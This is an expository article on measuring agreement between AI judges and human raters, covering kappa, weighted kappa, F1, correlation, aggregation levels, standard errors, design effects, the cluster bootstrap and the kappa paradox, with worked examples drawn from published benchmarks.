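# Choosing the level at which to compute agreement between AI judges and human raters

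## What judge–human agreement is and the levels at which it can be computed

An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of other models. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot gives sound legal advice can pay lawyers to grade its answers, or can prompt a language model to grade them against written instructions. Using a model is much cheaper, and judges now grade a large share of open-ended output such as summaries and medical conversations. To find out whether a judge's grades can replace human ones, evaluators have human raters grade a sample of the same outputs and compute judge–human agreement, a statistic that measures how closely the two sets of grades match.

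The aggregation level of an agreement figure is the group of grades used to compute it. An evaluator can compute agreement for one requirement in the scoring guide, one model under test, one type of task, or all the grades together. The same grades can give very different figures at different levels.

It is hard to evaluate an AI judge without comparing it with people. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), judges were originally meant to take over the work of human annotators, so researchers treat a judge as one more annotator and measure how well it agrees with the others. Agreement among judges is not a reliable substitute, because it can rise without any matching rise in agreement with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to improve a panel of five judges by rewriting the instructions on which the judges disagreed most. On SummEval, a collection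 of news summaries with expert ratings, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Many judges work from a rubric, a list of separately scored requirements called criteria. For the benchmark *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 questions in law and finance. Each criterion had to test exactly one thing, have a true-or-false answer, and contain all the information a grader would need. Some criteria describe faults, such as "The response discusses IRC Section 355" for a question to which that section of the US tax code is irrelevant. The judge and a human rater each decide whether a response meets each criterion. Their verdicts on the same response and criterion form a verdict pair, and every figure below is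 computed from verdict pairs.

### Coefficients of agreement

The simplest coefficient is percent agreement, the share of verdict pairs in which the two verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge and a human rater each decide whether 60 responses meet a criterion:

| | Human: met | Human: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| **Judge: not met** | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| **Total** | 40 | 20 | 60 |

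They agree on 34 + 18 = 52 responses, or 86.7%. Some of that is luck. A judge that handed out 36 "met" verdicts without reading anything would still match the human now and then. Cohen's kappa removes the matches that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. Here the judge gives "met" 60% of the time and the human 66.7% of the time, so by chance both would give "met" on 0.600 × 0.667 = 40% of responses and "not met" on 0.400 × 0.333 = 13.3%. Expected agreement is the sum, 53.3%, and kappa is (0.867 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533) = 0.71. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

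A typical published figure comes from *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), where a judge matched two human annotators on 89.3% of 664 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists ten studies with kappas from 0.59 to 0.88. Percent agreement and kappa can differ far more when almost all verdicts fall on one side. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares judges with each other and not with people, reports cases where percent agreement is high but chance-corrected agreement is near or below zero.

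Kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly called "substantial", but it is more informative to compare judge–human agreement with how well people agree among themselves on the same material. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports both. The judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), only slightly less often than the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%, κ = 0.76).

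Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits yes/no verdicts. On a five-level scale it seems wrong to count a 4 against a 5 as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, set out the weights. If the two raters choose levels i and j on an n-level scale, the pair earns credit of

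w = 1 − (|i − j| / (n − 1))^m

with m = 1 for linear weights and m = 2 for quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is then 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected weighted disagreement. On five levels, a miss by one level counts as a quarter of a full disagreement under linear weights and a sixteenth under quadratic weights.

The choice of agreement measure can change how strong the agreement looks. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge and human annotators scored 135 examples on a five-level scale for structure. They gave the same score only 66.7% of the time, but quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84 because their scores were within one level of each other 98.5% of the time. Weighting does not always raise kappa. Li and colleagues recomputed kappa for some radiologists' assessments on a three-level scale. For one set, plain, linear and quadratic kappa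 were 0.57, 0.67 and 0.75. For another, they were 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18, because that radiologist's errors were more often large.

Evaluations with yes/no criteria also use macro F1. The F1 score for one verdict is twice the number of times both raters gave it, divided by the sum of the number of times each rater gave it. In the table above, F1 for "met" is 2 × 34 / (36 + 40) = 0.89, and F1 for "not met" is 2 × 18 / (24 + 20) = 0.82. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.86, so both verdicts count equally even when one is rare. Macro F1 is not corrected for chance. A judge guessing at the rates in the table would score about 0.50 on macro F1 but 0 on kappa.

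This makes it risky to read one coefficient as if it were the other. Akyürek and colleagues compared several judges with pairs of experts over 101 tasks. The judge o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.603 with the experts, slightly above the 0.589 the experts had with each other. But its macro F1 with the experts was 0.801, below the experts' 0.813 with each other. The number of possible verdicts also affects the score. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, macro F1 between judges and annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no grading and from 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also award partial credit.

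### Agreement and correlation

Correlation coefficients answer a different question, namely whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the judge's score and the human score for response i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Kendall's tau looks only at order. It takes every possible pair of items and checks whether judge and human put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, the basic form is

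τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Three models make three pairs, so a judge that reverses one pair gets (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. This formula assumes that no two items have equal scores, and several variants exist for data with ties.

A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with human scores without ever matching them. Suppose human raters give four responses 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, and the judge scores each response one point lower. Pearson's r and tau are both 1, but percent agreement is 0 and plain kappa is −0.23. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.71 because every score is off by only one point. The average amount by which a judge scores above or below the human raters is its offset, here −1. A constant offset doesn't change a ranking of models, but it can make pass/fail decisions badly wrong.

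The distinction is less sharp for yes/no verdicts. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that Pearson's r and the tie-corrected version of Kendall's tau are equal on such data, provided both raters use both verdicts. Reporting both therefore adds no evidence. Kappa has the same numerator, but its denominator grows when the judge and human say "met" at different rates. For the 60 responses above, the rates are close, so r is 0.72 and kappa is 0.71. If the judge had instead passed only 20 of the 40 responses that the human passed, and no others, r would be 0.50 and kappa 0.40.

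The best-known attempt to test judges on this difference is *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Nvidia. It tested 54 language models as judges on 1,994 answers from six question-answering datasets. The judges and three human annotators compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. The second compared each judge's average kappa with the annotators to the kappas among the annotators themselves, which averaged 0.801. Judges more than one standard deviation below the human average failed. Of the 27 that passed, four agreed with the annotators unusually well.

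Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is insufficient for choosing a judge. They are right, but their data illustrate this less well than the headline numbers suggest. The nine judges that passed the first test and failed the second had the lowest correlations of the 36, between 0.800 and 0.823, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges without kappa. How many judges fail also depends on the second test's cutoff. At 1.96 standard deviations instead of one, 33 of the 36 pass. Their clearest example, a judge that scores 0.3 points too low and gets a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45, is hypothetical. Correlation cannot rule out that a judge's scores are badly offset, but the two coefficients mostly sorted these 54 models the same way.

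### Counting the pairs at each level

The amount of data behind an agreement figure depends on the level at which it is computed. For example, an evaluation might have 20 prompts, ten for each of two task types, three evaluated models (A, B and C), and a rubric of eight yes/no criteria that applies to every response. Three models answering 20 prompts produce 60 responses. If there is one human verdict on each criterion for each response, the evaluation yields 480 pairs of judge and human verdicts.

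| Aggregation level | Number of groups | Verdict pairs per group |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion on one model | 24 | 20 |
| One criterion, all models | 8 | 60 |
| One model, all criteria | 3 | 160 |
| One task type | 2 | 240 |
| Everything | 1 | 480 |

The data can be split further, but one criterion on one model within one task type has only ten pairs. The counts also somewhat overstate the amount of information, because all 480 pairs come from 60 responses to 20 prompts, and mistakes on the same response tend to be correlated. Extra raters can inflate the counts too, as in *EUDAIMONIA*, where the 180 judge–human comparisons come from 90 labelled items.

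The row for single criteria exists only because all 20 prompts share the same eight criteria. Such recurring criteria apply to many responses, so an evaluator can estimate agreement on each. In SummEval, for example, raters scored every summary on four aspects (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance). *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 summarisation systems and 100 articles for SummEval, which makes 1,600 scored summaries for each aspect. A recurring criterion can still have few verdicts. The sample of medical conversations that Han and Kim used has 1,000 verdicts spread over 34 recurring criteria, or about 29 for each.

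Other benchmarks use one-off criteria, each written for a single prompt. PRBench has 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 44,102 criteria for 144 research tasks, or roughly 300 per task, and evaluates 16 research agents. If human raters graded every agent's report in full, they would give more than 700,000 verdicts, but each criterion would still have only 16 verdict pairs.

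If the prompts in the 480-pair example had eight one-off criteria each, there would be 160 criteria with three pairs each, one per model. Percent agreement on a criterion could then be only 0, 33, 67 or 100%, which is too coarse to distinguish a criterion the judge misreads from one where it made a single mistake. The evaluator therefore has to group one-off criteria before any coefficient means much. Grouping by prompt (24 pairs), model (160) or task type (240) gives the same counts as with recurring criteria. The evaluator can also group criteria by subject, as Akyürek and colleagues did with 11 categories such as legal accuracy and handling of uncertainty. Agreement within a category could show that a judge struggles with legal accuracy, but not which kind of requirement it gets wrong.

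### Three operations under one name

After choosing the groups, someone who wants a single figure also has to combine them, and "aggregation" can refer to three different procedures. Gao and colleagues write them out for scores. Let xᵢⱼ be the judge's score for model i on prompt j and zᵢⱼ the human score, with N models and M prompts, and let c be any coefficient, such as Pearson's r.

- **Flattening** stacks all the pairs into one long table and computes one coefficient: c(all xᵢⱼ, all zᵢⱼ).
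- **Averaging coefficients** computes c separately for each group and takes the mean. With models as groups, this is (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ₁ … xᵢₘ, zᵢ₁ … zᵢₘ), where the last score in each list belongs to prompt M. Prompts or criteria can serve as the groups instead.
- **Averaging scores first** replaces each model's scores with their mean and then computes one coefficient across the N models: c(x̄₁ … x̄ₙ, z̄₁ … z̄ₙ), where the last mean belongs to model N.

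All three are in use. Akyürek and colleagues pooled the verdicts from their 101 tasks, which is flattening. Huang and colleagues computed macro F1 for each report and averaged the results, arriving at 0.893. The word "macro" is little help in telling the procedures apart, since it can refer to an average over verdicts or over groups; Han and Kim specify that their macro F1 averages the two verdicts and not the 34 criteria. (Kappa allows yet another procedure, pooled kappa, which averages observed and expected agreement across criteria before putting them into the formula.)

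The operations can give very different results. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo score texts from 1 to 5 and compared its scores with human ratings in datasets for summarisation, translation, dialogue and other tasks. Using the same scores and ratings each time, they found an average correlation across the datasets of 0.31 when they computed it within each system (each evaluated model) and averaged the coefficients, 0.51 when they flattened each dataset's scores into one list, and 0.92 when they averaged each system's scores first.

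Averaging produces the high figure because it lets errors cancel. Suppose 15 of the judge's 160 verdicts on model A are wrong passes and another 15 are wrong fails. Percent agreement is 81%, yet the judge's average score for model A equals the human average. The flattened figure is usually higher than the within-model one because it also rewards a judge for scoring a plainly better model higher, even if the judge cannot tell that model's good responses from its bad ones. The right procedure depends on what the figure is for, but it should be clear which one was used. Gao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of grouping and coefficient on SummEval. No two ranked the 32 automatic scoring methods identically, and changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing the coefficient.

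Confusingly, papers use "item level" for different calculations. Gao and colleagues use it to mean computing one coefficient per system and then averaging the coefficients. Rao and Callison-Burch instead reduce all the verdicts on one response to a single pass or fail, then compute agreement over responses, which would leave 60 pairs in the example. They recommend reporting the flattened, per-criterion and item-level figures whenever a rubric has more than a handful of criteria, and naming the level whenever a paper reports only one figure.

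Agreement figures computed over larger groups of verdicts are steadier but less specific. In the example, one changed verdict moves overall percent agreement by 0.2 points, but moves the figure for one criterion on one model by five points. The overall figure can be high even when the judge does little better than guessing on one of the eight criteria.

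## How many ratings each level needs

An agreement figure comes from a sample of responses, and a different sample would have given a different figure. The standard error is the standard deviation kappa would show if the evaluator repeated the exercise many times with fresh responses. The estimate's margin is 1.96 standard errors. Unless the sample is very small, the interval from one margin below the estimate to one margin above it covers the true value about 95% of the time.

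### The standard error of kappa

The simplest large-sample formula is

SE = √( p_o(1 − p_o) / (n(1 − p_e)²) )

where p_o is observed agreement, p_e is expected agreement and n is the number of verdict pairs. The part p_o(1 − p_o)/n is familiar from opinion polls, as the variance of a percentage estimated from n independent answers. The part (1 − p_e)² appears because kappa divides by 1 − p_e, which magnifies any error in observed agreement. When both raters give "met" half the time, p_e is 0.5, so an error of one percentage point in agreement becomes an error of 0.02 in kappa.

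Suppose the judge in the 480-pair example has a kappa of 0.70. With balanced verdicts, p_o is 0.85 and the standard error is 0.714/√n. If raters instead give "met" 95% of the time, p_e rises to 0.905, the same kappa requires a p_o of 0.9715, and the standard error rises to 1.75/√n.

| Aggregation level | Verdict pairs | Margin, balanced verdicts | Margin, 95% "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion on one model | 20 | ±0.31 | ±0.77 |
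| One criterion, all models | 60 | ±0.18 | ±0.44 |
| One model, all criteria | 160 | ±0.11 | ±0.27 |
| One task type | 240 | ±0.09 | ±0.22 |
| Everything | 480 | ±0.06 | ±0.16 |

Halving a margin takes four times as many pairs. With balanced verdicts, a margin of ±0.10 needs 196 independent pairs and ±0.05 needs 784. The kappa of 0.71 for the 60 responses tabulated earlier has a margin of ±0.18, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.90. That range is wider than the band people call "substantial".

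Published validations are often about this size. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* checked its judges on 135 items each, and found a kappa of 0.82 for judging scientific validity and 0.77 for judging whether a model had memorised a formula. Even with balanced verdicts, the margins would be about ±0.10, so the data don't show which task the judges did better. Medical researchers, who have used kappa for much longer, often leave the margin out too. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, cite a review of 49 fetal heart monitoring studies, few of which reported confidence intervals. In their worked example, two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 recordings, for a kappa of 0.69. The formula gives that figure a margin of ±0.33.

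### Where the formula fails

The last column of the table should not be taken literally. An interval of 0.70 ± 0.44 runs up to 1.14, and kappa cannot exceed 1. The underlying problem is that at a base rate of 95%, only about three of the 60 responses fail the criterion, and kappa depends almost entirely on those three. If the judge and the human each say "not met" three times, kappa has only four possible values: 1, 0.65, 0.30 and −0.05, for three, two, one or no failures in common. No smooth interval describes that well. (Base rates also change the value of kappa itself. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, the same 88% agreement on 60 eyes gives 0.18 or 0.77.)

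Even when verdicts are balanced, a high kappa makes the normal approximation less accurate. The estimate cannot go above 1, so its sampling distribution has a long tail towards lower values. Vanbelle (2017) simulated this in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* and found the approximation worst when kappa was 0.8 and there were only 20 or 30 patients.

The standard error formula fails at perfect agreement. If p_o is 1, it gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 14% would still match a human on 20 out of 20 responses about one time in 20, and with balanced verdicts, such a judge has a kappa of only 0.72. Vanbelle rightly gave no standard error when two ratings of the same swallowing examinations agreed perfectly.

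### Why flattening overstates precision

The margins so far assume that the verdict pairs are independent. They usually aren't after flattening, because mistakes on the same response tend to be correlated. A judge's eighth verdict on a response therefore adds less information than its first.

The design effect measures the loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling design, divided by the variance under simple random sampling. If the data fall into clusters of equal size, it is approximately

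DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of observations in a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if the judge's errors on one criterion are unrelated to its errors on the others, and 1 if the judge is always right on every criterion of a response or wrong on every one.

With eight criteria per response and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. The 480 pairs therefore carry as much information as 480/2.4 = 200 independent ones. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so ±0.06 becomes ±0.10.

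This makes a figure for one model, which looked much more precise, about as uncertain as a figure for one criterion. One model's 160 pairs count as 67 independent pairs, which gives a margin of ±0.17. The margin for one criterion stays at ±0.18, because its 60 pairs come from 60 different responses (although three responses to the same prompt may also be related). Longer rubrics don't help much. Going from 8 criteria to 30 would raise the total from 480 pairs to 1,800, but the equivalent number of independent pairs only from 200 to 265.

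The value of 0.2 is an assumption. Evaluations seldom report the real value, but readers can sometimes calculate it. In the first human study in *EUDAIMONIA*, two annotators labelled each of the 90 items, giving 180 comparisons with the judge. The annotators disagreed on 10 items, and since the verdicts were yes/no, the judge matched exactly one annotator on each of those. The judge had 156 matches in total, so it must have matched both annotators on 73 of the other 80 items and neither on 7. The intraclass correlation is therefore about 0.52 and the design effect 1.5. The 180 comparisons are equivalent to about 118 independent ones, so the margin around the kappa of 0.71 is about ±0.13 instead of ±0.11.

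The correction is modest there because each cluster has only two members. Large clusters reduce the effective sample size much more, even at low correlations. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to false medical claims, validated its judge on 480 items and reports a kappa of 0.866. Its planning allowed for a design effect, which most evaluations don't do. But the sample covers only ten medical questions, with 48 items each. An intraclass correlation of just 0.05 would make the 480 items equivalent to 143 independent ones. Real correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when chatbots name individual people, measured 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. That correlation concerns the content of responses, not a judge's errors, so it is only a rough guide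 to what a judge validation might find.

Clustering has the opposite effect on comparisons between models that answered the same prompts. A prompt that is hard to judge tends to lower agreement for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one agreement figure from the other. *Who Gets Named* leaves the design effect out of its comparisons between models on the grounds that it would correct in the wrong direction.

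Vanbelle simulated pairs of kappas that were truly equal and compared them using a test that should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. When the analysis ignored clusters, the rate of false differences rose far above 5% once the correlation within clusters passed about 0.3.

### The cluster bootstrap

Dividing n by the design effect is only a first approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, and it requires a value for ρ. The cluster bootstrap needs no such value. It uses the data to imitate the drawing of new samples, while keeping related verdicts together. For the 480-pair example, with its 20 prompts, the steps are:

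1. Draw 20 prompts at random from the 20, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will come up twice or more, and on average about seven will not come up at all.
2. For every prompt drawn, take all 24 of its verdict pairs (three models times eight criteria). A prompt drawn twice contributes its pairs twice.
3. Compute kappa from the resulting 480 pairs.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times and keep every kappa.
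5. Sort the kappas. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% interval.

The same steps work for macro F1, a correlation or an average over criteria, since only the third step changes. If the evaluator fixed the number of prompts for each task type in advance, the first step should draw ten prompts from each type. To compare two judges, the evaluator computes both kappas in each resample and records the difference. Han and Kim used this paired version, with 10,000 resamples, to compare their original and rewritten instructions.

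A radiology study, *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, resampled patients, keeping all of each patient's lesions together, because a new study would recruit new patients and could not pick lesions separately. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who would write new prompts next time but keep the rubric should resample prompts, not individual criteria. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which tests judges on edited versions of the same texts, also resamples each base text together with all its edits. Resampling the 480 pairs one by one would reproduce the margin of ±0.06, which is too narrow.

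The bootstrap cannot make up for a small number of clusters. Han and Kim's evaluation on SummEval covers 320 summaries of only 20 news articles. Their sample of medical conversations is much less affected, because its 1,000 verdicts come from 890 conversations. In Vanbelle's simulations, methods that accounted for clustering mostly kept the false alarm rate near 5% with as few as 20 clusters, though each cluster had at most four items.

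Resampling also can't produce disagreements that the sample lacks, so if the judge and human agree on every pair, every resample gives the same perfect score. Rare verdicts cause a related problem. If all the responses that fail a criterion belong to one prompt, that prompt will be missing from about 36% of resamples, and the human verdicts in those resamples will all be passes.

### The lowest of many figures

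An evaluator with eight per-criterion kappas will look first at the lowest one, which is lowest partly by chance. Suppose the judge's true kappa is 0.70 on all eight criteria, with 60 balanced pairs each and a standard error of 0.092. The lowest of eight independent values from a normal distribution falls, on average, 1.42 standard deviations below the mean. The worst criterion would therefore average about 0.57 and the best about 0.83, even though the judge is equally good at all of them. With 34 criteria and 29 pairs each, as in Han and Kim's medical sample, the worst would average about 0.42.

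If the evaluator rewrites the criterion with the lowest kappa and tests it on new responses, its kappa will probably rise whether or not the new wording is better, so a useless rewrite can look successful. A fairer test would also collect new verdicts under the old wording. Partial pooling, which moves each criterion's kappa towards the overall mean, offers some protection without new data.

The intervals need to be wider for the same reason. Each 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of eight independent intervals misses is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of intervals. With eight criteria, each interval then extends 2.73 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so the margin grows from ±0.18 to ±0.25.

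Holm's procedure corrects for running several tests, and is less conservative than holding every test to the strictest threshold. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The smallest p-value must pass the strictest threshold (0.05 divided by the number of tests), the next smallest a slightly looser one, and so on until one fails. Han and Kim applied the procedure to nine planned comparisons. On the medical conversations, rewriting the instructions lowered macro F1 against physicians by 0.023. The ordinary 95% interval, from −0.043 to −0.003, excluded zero, but the p-value after Holm's correction was 0.155, so they did not report a significant decrease.

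Chance could explain much of the spread in kappa between requirements in the second human study in *EUDAIMONIA*. Two annotators labelled 20 responses for each of nine requirements, giving 40 comparisons with the judge per requirement. Kappa was 0.65 overall and ranged from 0.42 for deference (going along with whatever the user claims) to 0.95 for fabricated personal information. After allowing for the paired labels, as above, each requirement has about 26 independent comparisons and a standard error near 0.15. Even if the judge's true kappa were 0.65 on all nine requirements, the lowest estimate would on average be about 0.43 and the highest about 0.87. The 0.42 is therefore weak evidence that the judge is worse at labelling deference than the other requirements.

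The case is somewhat stronger for flattery, where kappa was 0.44. The annotators agreed with each other on 90% of those responses, and the judge agreed with them on only 70%. Two judges from other companies each agreed with them on 65%, which makes it less likely that the first judge's low agreement was due to chance, though the three results are not independent because they come from the same 20 responses.

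*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller validation. The benchmark tests whether assistants act on needs that users imply but never state. "Emergent" tests require an inference from one detail, "critical" tests require combining several details, and "recovery" tests check whether the assistant adds something useful after the user says the task is finished. Human raters and a GPT-5.4 judge graded responses as pass, partial or fail. The sample had 20 items of each type, but only 45 of the 60 received the three ratings needed for a majority verdict.

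| Type of test | Items | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 18 | 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| Critical | 13 | 0.51 | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Emergent | 14 | 0.40 | 0.02 to 0.84 |

The two lower intervals both contain 0.79, and each runs from roughly chance to excellent agreement. Harfi and colleagues sensibly treat the table as indicating direction rather than a precise ranking. The order is the same when they use all 258 individual ratings, but those ratings come from the same sample of items, so they don't independently confirm the order.

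They were stricter about the five evaluated models, which had between 7 and 11 items each. They reported percent agreement, which ranged from 57% to 73%, and declined to estimate kappa intervals. This was reasonable because the lowest figure is 4 matches out of 7, and one more match would have raised it to 71%, close to the highest. A standard exact interval for 4 out of 7 runs from 18% to 90%.

### How many essays reveal an offset

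Finding out that a judge is too harsh can take far less data than estimating how well it agrees with people. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five openly available models on student essays from three datasets. It looked for the smallest sample that revealed an offset between judge and human scores for each combination of model, trait, prompt style and data split. The sample started at five essays and grew by five at a time until a 95% bootstrap interval for the average difference between the scores excluded zero.

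| Dataset | What the raters scored | Median essays needed | 90th percentile | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 5 | 176 | 650 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall quality | 10 | 176 | 1,460 |

In 2 of the 60 combinations for DREsS, even the full dataset revealed no offset.

The wide range follows from a simple relation. The margin of an average is 1.96s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual differences. An offset of size b therefore becomes visible at roughly

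n = (1.96s / b)²

and an offset half as large needs four times as many essays. Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest of the five models, scored grammar in ELLIPSE about one point too low on a five-point scale, and five essays were enough to show it. On overall quality in ASAP 2.0, with the full scoring guidelines in the prompt, its offset was only −0.05 on a six-point scale. Detecting that took 515 essays in one half of the data and 1,460 in the other. With s at 0.8, the formula gives about 980.

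The smallest counts are too low to use as targets. If all five differences in the first sample have the same sign, the bootstrap interval must exclude zero, and for a judge with no offset this would happen about one time in 16. Checking again after every five essays, and stopping the first time the interval excludes zero, makes a false alarm more likely. This hardly matters for an offset of a full point, but it matters more for mild offsets.

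Kucia and colleagues recommend using small human-scored samples to correct a judge's scores. This requires knowing the size of the judge's offset, not just its direction. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, five essays give the correction a margin of error of at least ±0.5, while 50 essays reduce it to ±0.17.

A judge can still agree poorly with people after its offset is corrected. On the content of essays in DREsS, Llama 3.1 70B with a short prompt had an offset of only 0.18, but its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.39 because it scored some essays too high and others too low. A sample large enough to reveal an offset may give almost no information about agreement on individual items. With five pairs of yes/no verdicts, for example, a kappa of 0.70 would have a margin of error of ±0.63.

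## Ties, lopsided verdicts and coefficients that cannot be computed

A yes/no criterion sorts responses into two groups, and any two responses in the same group tie. The 60 responses in the running example form 1,770 pairs. If the human raters pass 30 and fail 30, 870 of the pairs (49%) tie. If they pass 57 and fail 3, 1,599 pairs (90%) tie. Only the remaining 171 pairs can count as agreements or disagreements in Kendall's tau, and each includes one of the three failed responses.

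Small groups often contain nothing but ties. Suppose an evaluator wants to know, prompt by prompt, whether the judge puts the three models in the right order on one criterion. With a base rate of 95% and independent verdicts, all three models receive the same human verdict on about 86% of prompts (0.95³ + 0.05³). Those prompts have no order for the judge to reproduce, and the formulas for Pearson's r and the tie-corrected tau divide by zero. Only about three of the 20 prompts would have a defined correlation, or fewer if the judge's verdicts don't vary on some of them. Even at a base rate of 50%, the human verdicts would be identical on a quarter of prompts.

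Averaging removes most ties, because an average can take many more values than a single verdict can. One verdict has two possible values, an average over eight criteria has nine, and a model's average over 160 verdicts has 161. If two models are equally good and the base rate is 95%, the chance that they tie falls from about 90% on one criterion to 52% on the average of eight and 10% on the average of 160 (again assuming independent verdicts). *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) calls ties "very rare" in comparisons between whole translation systems.

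The share of ties depends on how translations are grouped, as well as on averaging. In the English–German data, where expert translators marked the errors in each translation, 34% of all pairs of translations tied, compared with 53% of pairs from the same source sentence. This is probably because most systems translate an easy sentence without any errors.

### Kappa when almost every response passes

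Suppose the judge and the human each fail one of the 60 responses, but not the same one. They agree on 58 responses, or 96.67%. Each passes 59 out of 60, so expected agreement is (59/60)² + (1/60)², or 96.72%. Observed agreement is slightly lower than that, and kappa is about −0.02. A single verdict can move kappa across most of its range:

| Verdicts on 60 responses | Percent agreement | Kappa |
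|---|---|---|
| Both raters fail the same response | 100% | 1 |
| Only the human fails a response | 98.3% | 0 |
| Each rater fails a different response | 96.7% | −0.02 |
| Both raters pass everything | 100% | 0/0, undefined |

Kappa is exactly 0 whenever one rater gives the same verdict throughout and the other doesn't, because observed and expected agreement are then equal.

Much the same can happen on longer scales. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates the extraction of legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave almost every item a 4 or a 5. Their scores for the form of the summaries matched 78.6% of the time and were never more than a point apart, yet both linear and quadratic kappa were −0.11. Fourteen items would produce these figures if one annotator gave a 4 to one item, the other gave a 4 to two different items, and all their other scores were 5. Both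 annotators gave every item a 5 on another dimension, which left kappa undefined. Linear kappa was 0.91 for the number of citations per item, which varied much more.

Splitting data into smaller groups can create this problem even when the whole dataset is fairly balanced. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) sorted search queries and documents into clusters by meaning and compared a judge's relevance labels with human labels within each cluster. Kappa fell towards zero in clusters where nearly all the labels were the same.

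### Changing the correction for chance

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, regard the low values as biased and favour AC1, a coefficient devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. For yes/no verdicts it is

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' shares of "met" verdicts. This quantity is at most 0.5, when verdicts are balanced, and it shrinks to 0 as they become one-sided. Kappa's expected agreement does the opposite and rises towards 1. Gwet's objection, according to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, is that agreement by chance should never exceed 0.5. Two raters who pass nearly everything may be doing so because nearly everything is good, and it seems wrong to count all that agreement as luck.

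If the judge and the human each fail one of 60 responses, but not the same one, their average pass rate π is 0.983, expected agreement is 0.033 and AC1 is 0.97. If both pass every response, AC1 is 1.

A simpler alternative is PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), which fixes expected agreement at 1/k for k possible verdicts. With yes/no verdicts it equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed proportion of agreement, so it adds nothing to percent agreement. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, counts a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between judge and human. For a yes/no field, that threshold is 85% agreement, which a judge could reach by passing every response if the human raters failed no more than 15% of them.

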